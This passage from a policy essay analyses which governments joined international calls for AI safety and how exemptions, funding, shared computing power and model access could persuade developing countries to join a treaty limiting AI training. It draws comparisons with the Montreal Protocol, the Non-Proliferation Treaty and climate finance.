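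Such offers can make a restrictive agreement less attractive. If China gives open models to any friendly country, members of the agreement gain nothing from a promise of the same models. If the United States sells chips on better terms to countries that stay out of UN bodies, a country that joins one loses the discount. In the participation condition, the first offer lowers S and the second raises C. A small country would need more persuading to join, even if its view of AI risk hadn't changed.

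The two powers could reverse this if they both reserved their best models and chips for members. Nearly every country would then lose a lot by staying out, but the two powers would also be acting as gatekeepers.

### Why some governments signed and others didn't

If countries had decided whether to sign the Call by what they stood to lose, those with no frontier plans would have signed most readily and would-be developers least. India's absence fits that prediction, but much else does not. Nigeria and Pakistan had far less to lose than India and were also absent, while the Emirates signed despite its data centres and its own models. Finland and Estonia signed too. They later told other EU members that Europe could still compete at the frontier and should invest in its own advanced models, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.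 Industrial ambition didn't stop those governments from asking for testing, perhaps because they expected their companies to pass it.

Sovereignty explains India's absence at least as well as cost does. India had endorsed warnings about AI before, signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 alongside Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, according to the UK government. In 2024 India, Kenya and Nigeria signed a statement in Seoul that frontier AI could pose "severe risks" by helping people make chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. All four countries also signed the Paris summit statement in 2025, as did China, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). September's Call added a proposal for an institution that could verify what states and companies do. A government that claims the right to build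 its own models might well refuse such inspections even if it accepts the warnings.

Concern for sovereignty can't be the whole explanation, because Türkiye and South Africa also care about theirs. Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI, and South Africa's foreign minister wanted a stake in the rules. For them, an international body may have looked like a way to gain influence over a technology that others control.

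Loyalty to Washington explains little about who signed. Eleven of the 20 countries that signed at launch belong to NATO, yet they signed a text that the United States did not, two days after Trump had vowed to protect the AI industry from what he called its "destruction", as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports. Closeness to the organisers explains more, since 11 of the 20 are European. Støre said Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had answered his message within ten minutes to say that Canada was in. Leaders outside that circle may have heard about the Call too late to sign before the launch.

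France's absence from the launch list is misleading, because France evidently had no objection to the substance. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that France and Britain might prefer leading their own initiative to signing someone else's. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted one, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and cites the Nordic Call as groundwork, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

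Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. No developing country was among the first signatories in Paris. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Britain still plans to pursue AI standards through the G20, which it chairs in 2027, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

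Distrust of the leading states could lead a government to join a restrictive agreement or to refuse. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, a step that Macron called "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek. A government might conclude that it needs an international body to stop Washington from deciding alone who gets access, or it might expect Washington to dominate that body as well. Pakistan expressed both views in its speech to the Security Council. Distrust therefore explains little about who joins without evidence of each government's reasoning.

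The Call would hardly have reduced AI's benefits for developing countries, so it is a poor test of whether the prospect of losing those benefits keeps them out of restrictive agreements. Five of them signed at launch, which shows only that they would support testing and verification when they gave up almost nothing by doing so. The absence of the others doesn't show that they feared losing AI's benefits.

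A draft treaty with a specific compute limit would be a better test of the participation condition. If the limit were 10^24 operations, the condition predicts that India would stay out unless it received a great deal in return, and that Kenya's decision would depend on whether it wanted to train its own large Swahili model. At 10^26, neither country would give up much in the next few years by joining. If India still refused, the forgone benefits would be an unlikely reason, and negotiators would have to consider sovereignty or distrust.

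## Exemptions, money and access as terms for joining

Treaties that limit a useful technology often have to offer something to the countries that expect to lose by them. Negotiators have offered later deadlines, money, and access to a safer form of the technology. An offer can persuade a country to sign without making up for its people's losses, because it only has to outweigh what the country loses by joining. It can also fail later if the countries that made it stop paying, or if the technology they share turns out to be the one they wanted to contain.

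### The Montreal Protocol: more time, then money

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. A developing country could delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year, at a time when Americans were using more than a kilogram each.

China and India still stayed out. They had more than a third of the world's people, few of whom owned a refrigerator yet. A later deadline would not help them pay for new equipment or for substitutes that Western companies had patented. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs entirely and created the Multilateral Fund to meet developing countries' "agreed incremental costs". The fund would pay for a refrigerator factory to switch to another coolant, but not for the factory itself. It began with $160 million for three years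 and could grow by $80 million if more countries joined, which in practice meant China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

This sequence suggests that the money mattered, but countries also faced other pressures to join. Members had agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and manufacturers were already introducing substitutes.

Governments have since put more than $4 billion into the fund. Developing countries ended nearly all their use of CFCs by the 2010 deadline, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040. In 2018, however, atmospheric measurements showed that someone was making one of the banned gases again, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The ozone layer could recover despite a few years of cheating, but a single hidden training run might do the harm that an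 AI agreement is meant to prevent.

The London changes also protected the recipients. The amended text says that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on whether they receive money and technology. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries runs the fund, so poorer countries help manage the money as well as receive it.

Incremental cost is harder to define for AI than for refrigerants. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, and where small AI can do a job, a fund could similarly pay to adapt and install it. But if the job needs a model that nobody may train, there is no substitute to buy, and negotiators would have to put a price on the benefits of a model that was never built.

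### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offered technology instead of money. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. Other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, Article IV affirmed their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

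India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, mainly because it set different rules for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The treaty's offer of help with civilian reactors did not address that objection. Similarly, free computing power might not persuade an Indian government to accept an AI cap it saw as unequal.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of equipment for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, even to treaty members. Developing countries complained that the suppliers had narrowed the promise in Article IV after others had already given up nuclear weapons. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main rule, which let India buy reactors and fuel while keeping its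 weapons. India had never joined the treaty, so countries that had joined decades earlier could reasonably question what they had gained from membership.

Scholars disagree about whether civilian nuclear aid helped to spread weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received such aid were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to nuclear weapons, partly because they make a country easier to watch and more vulnerable to sanctions. Peaceful and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI. Reactor fuel needs further processing before it can go into a bomb, and inspectors can look for that processing. A general-purpose model that helps a pharmacist might also help a poisoner, who would only need to ask it a different question.

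Several AI proposals borrow from this bargain. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests offering access to safe AI as an incentive to join a governance regime. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) explores a non-proliferation treaty for AI and how governments could encourage others to take part.

### Climate finance

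At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. The OECD counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and found that the target was first met in 2022. Much of the money came as loans. Oxfam estimated that the support counted for 2020 was worth no more than $24.5 billion.

The promise had no formula for how much each country owed and no agreed rule for what counted. In 2024 the parties set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, although developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. Smaller funds also struggle to raise money. By 17 November, the Adaptation Fund had gathered $50 million in pledges at this year's climate summit in Antalya (Lee, 2026, *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million*). In 2024 it had sought $300 million.

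The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the same summit, COP31, recognises that developing countries need finance, data, computing capacity and skills to use AI for climate action. But its objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations", so they are even weaker than the $100 billion promise.

### What the AI proposals offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies three things that could be shared: the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) aims to share money and technology and to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

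The table rates the main terms, including exemptions. The ratings are judgements, explained below.

| Term | Does it replace the gain forgone? | Does it spread dangerous capability? | Is it credible after a country joins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models that a company hosts | Partly; under a cap there are no newer models to share | Little, if the company screens use | Weak, because the company can switch it off |
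| Open weights | Partly, and local teams can adapt them | Potentially a lot, and permanently | Strong once published |
| Chips or cloud computing | Mostly for countries that want to build AI | Some, depending on monitoring | Strong for chips delivered, weak for cloud credits |
| Applications for health, farming and schools | Yes, for many existing uses | Little | Strong if the country can run them itself |
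| Training people | Slowly | Some | Strong, but people may emigrate |
| A share of revenue | Only losses that money can make up | Only if it buys AI resources | Weak if donors decide every year |
| Exemption from the limit | It avoids the loss | Depends on its scope | Strong, unless others control the chips |

Price is a barrier to using hosted models. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues put at 20 per cent or more of average income in low-income countries. A subsidy would help people who already have a device and a connection. It would work particularly well under a treaty that restricts the release of models, because the treaty could give its members access to better models that would not exist if training were capped.

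Hosted access also depends on the host continuing to provide it. In June, the Trump administration decided to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, which gave other governments a reason to doubt that it will. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared benefits and then loses them could end up more vulnerable than before.

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are public, so countries promised open weights can rely on keeping them, but the release is dangerous if the model proves harmful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) asked India to include open-weight models in the New Delhi Declaration, along with representative datasets and responsible licensing. Releasing the weights of models no more capable than those already public would add little danger.

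For newer models, a treaty could keep access revocable but let a committee like the Multilateral Fund's, rather than any single supplier, decide when to withdraw a model and for how long. Small states might welcome that power. At a November summit on AI safety in Barbados, Mia Mottley agreed that a government should be able to cut off access to models urgently, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*.

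A single international laboratory would need such a committee even more, because its members would have no other supplier. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) pairs a global moratorium with a way to distribute benefits among participating states. All nations could join, but the laboratory might have to recruit researchers selectively to prevent misuse. Some members might therefore receive benefits without having any of their own people on its staff.

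Sharing computing power would most help governments that want to build their own AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes regional hubs with shared computing power and multilingual data. A voluntary trust fund or a system of credits could support the hubs, which would be easier to monitor than chips scattered across many ministries. Dennis and colleagues add that cloud providers could check whether customers were training high-risk models, but some recipients would see those checks as foreign control.

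Dennis and colleagues also worry that moving chips away from the leading developers would slow progress at the frontier. Under a cap, the parties would already have chosen that slowdown, and the leading companies might have chips to spare.

Skills are harder to take back than cloud credits, but trained people can emigrate. By one estimate that Dennis and colleagues cite, only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Without local jobs for its graduates, a training programme could supply staff to laboratories in California.

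Narrow-purpose applications, such as a crop-disease detector, would preserve many of the gains that researchers have measured, with little danger. Dennis and colleagues recommend funding them and basic digital infrastructure now. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests patent pools and cheaper licences for poorer countries, arrangements that helped spread life-saving medicines.

Money has the advantage that a country can spend it on whatever it needs most, including electricity. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit to donating part of any profits above a very high threshold. If restraint reduced those profits, companies would donate least when countries had the strongest claim to compensation. Governments could tax AI companies and increase foreign aid instead, but voters might object. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target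 of 0.7 per cent of national income.

### The UN fund and the money raised so far

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members asked the secretary-general to propose voluntary ways to fund AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. His report proposed an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The secretary-general's options include bonds that raise money against donors' future pledges, and debt relief for countries that agree to spend on AI capacity.

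António Guterres told the New Delhi summit in February that the target for his proposed AI fund was $3 billion, less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. The fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI ecosystems, according to the United Nations text of his remarks. He was still proposing it when he spoke in Barbados on 23 November. By then a UN-backed network for building AI capacity had 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Neither WAM nor UA.News reports a pledge to the fund.

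Other donors have committed money outside it:

- The Gates Foundation promised $1 billion over two years, as 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара* reports. About $400 million is for health, $400 million for education, $100 million for farming and $100 million for data in neglected languages.
- The United Arab Emirates launched a $1 billion initiative for Africa in November 2025. A year later it was deploying just over a tenth of the money, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). Abu Dhabi's export office helps to run it and finances Emirati companies that sell to Africa, so part of the benefit returns to the donor.
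- The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were moving their AI 10 Billion Initiative into implementation in October, starting with five countries, according to Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*. They still have to raise the money.

Even if donors met the UN target, the fund would have only about 56 cents for each of the 5.4 billion people in developing countries. Under the IMF's optimistic forecast, delaying all of AI's gains by two years would leave low-income countries about 0.5 per cent poorer after ten years, or $10 a year for someone who earns $2,000.

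The comparison may undervalue the fund. A dollar spent on connections or training might bring much more than a dollar of benefit, since Africa loses far more of AI's potential to poor preparation than it would to a short delay. Guterres also wants the fund to help countries test systems in local conditions, which could protect people from AI that works badly in their languages.

If the fund were spent on chips, it would pay for training that the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues forbids, unless the chips stayed under supervision. At the price implied by the treaty, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100 chips. If some 130 developing countries shared them equally, each would get about 740, enough to reach the treaty's training limit of 10^24 operations in under six weeks.

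### Exemptions by use and by country

An exemption costs donors nothing and does not depend on annual payments. Governments could exempt AI for health, farming and education, or exempt developing countries from part of the limit.

Exempting AI by use works well for software that does one job. A model that reads chest X-rays cannot plan a cyberattack, and the draft treaty already exempts narrow applications. But the tools in the Nairobi clinics and the Benin City classrooms ran on general-purpose models. An inspector can measure how much computing power a training run uses, but cannot tell from this whether the finished model will teach English or write malware. If negotiators exempted large general models trained "for health", any developer could claim a medical purpose. Biology is particularly hard because a model that helps design drugs may also help design toxins.

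Regulators could exempt certain users instead. A company might have to withhold its newest model from the public but could still offer it to licensed hospitals, in Lagos as well as London, and screen their requests. This would reduce the benefits lost to restricted release, but not those lost to a cap on training.

Exempting countries would follow the Montreal Protocol more closely, but AI would need a different formula. The harm from CFCs depended on the total released, so an allowance per person kept the harm within known bounds. The danger from AI may instead depend on the size of the largest single training run. If each country got computing power in proportion to its population, India could put 1.4 billion people's allowances into one run.

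A higher limit for each training run would avoid this. Suppose most countries could use up to 10^24 operations and developing countries up to 10^25. India could then train a model in its own languages with two and a half times the computing power used for DeepSeek-R1. Training would take about ten weeks on the 4,000 chips that its government lent to Sarvam AI. At first the higher limit would add little danger, because anyone can already download models trained on a similar scale.

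The exemption would allow more capable AI as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a run of 10^25 operations in two years would achieve what takes 9 × 10^25 today. To keep the permitted capability constant, negotiators would have to lower the higher limit by two-thirds a year or restrict research into better algorithms, as the draft treaty does.

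They would also have to stop foreign companies from using the exemption. An American laboratory could rent a data centre in Malaysia and train there under the higher limit. The rule should therefore depend on who trains and controls the model as well as where the chips are. An exemption is also useless if nobody will sell the country chips, as developing countries learned from the restrictions on nuclear equipment, so the country would need a guaranteed right to buy them.

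### Keeping the promise after a country joins

On the day it joins, a government gives up its freedom to train large models, but it may wait years for the benefits. The leading states have less reason to provide them once it has signed.

Suppose joining costs a country $20 million a year for ten years, and donors promise it $30 million a year in return. If the donors pay in full, the country gains $100 million by joining. But if there is a 20 per cent chance each year that they stop for good, the country can expect only about $107 million in payments against costs of $200 million, an expected loss of about $93 million.

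If a further clause ended the country's duties whenever payments stopped, the country would gain $10 million in each year that the donors paid and lose nothing afterwards. Its expected gain would be about $36 million before discounting. The London changes to the Montreal Protocol worked partly in this way, because they tied what developing countries could do to the help they received.

Under the clause, a budget dispute in Washington could release another country to train a model that the treaty was meant to prevent. Donors could reduce that risk by paying several years' money into a joint account in advance. But donors also worry that a country will take the money and cheat. The UN report's proposal to release grants only when countries reach set goals would help protect donors, but it would not protect recipients.

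A threat to leave also works only for countries whose departure would matter. India could make such a threat, but Malawi has no large training programme to restart. Malawi would do better under a common fund with the same rules for everyone, because donors who needed to keep India in would have to keep paying Malawi too.

### Whether the benefits are owed anyway

Some people object to making these benefits conditional on joining a treaty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative refers to an internationally recognised right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. The objection is that people's rights should not depend on whether their government signs a treaty, especially when they have no say in the decision. A patient in Niger, for example, would bear the consequences if Niger did not join but could not make it join.

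The offer can also be coercive. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict a technology that would have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. The other country would be making concessions for access it would have had anyway. To judge whether an offer is a real benefit, a government should compare it with what it could have got before the restrictions, rather than what it has under them.

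Supporters of such terms reply that rich countries have seldom shared enough when they got nothing in return. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American policy, argues that offers of money or monitored access to advanced models could make agreements possible that benefit all sides. A treaty can also turn an unenforced moral claim into an obligation to pay a set amount by a set date. China and India secured a fund in 1990 because other countries needed them in the Montreal Protocol, and many countries without that leverage have since drawn on it.

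The reply is convincing for benefits that carry some danger or that make up for the duties of membership, such as chips and access to the newest models. A supplier has a safety reason to ask for inspections before it delivers a thousand chips, but not to keep a tuberculosis screening tool or a monsoon forecast from a country that refuses to sign. Withholding those tools would hurt patients and farmers. It would also be a weak threat, because the Gates Foundation and others already pay for such tools.
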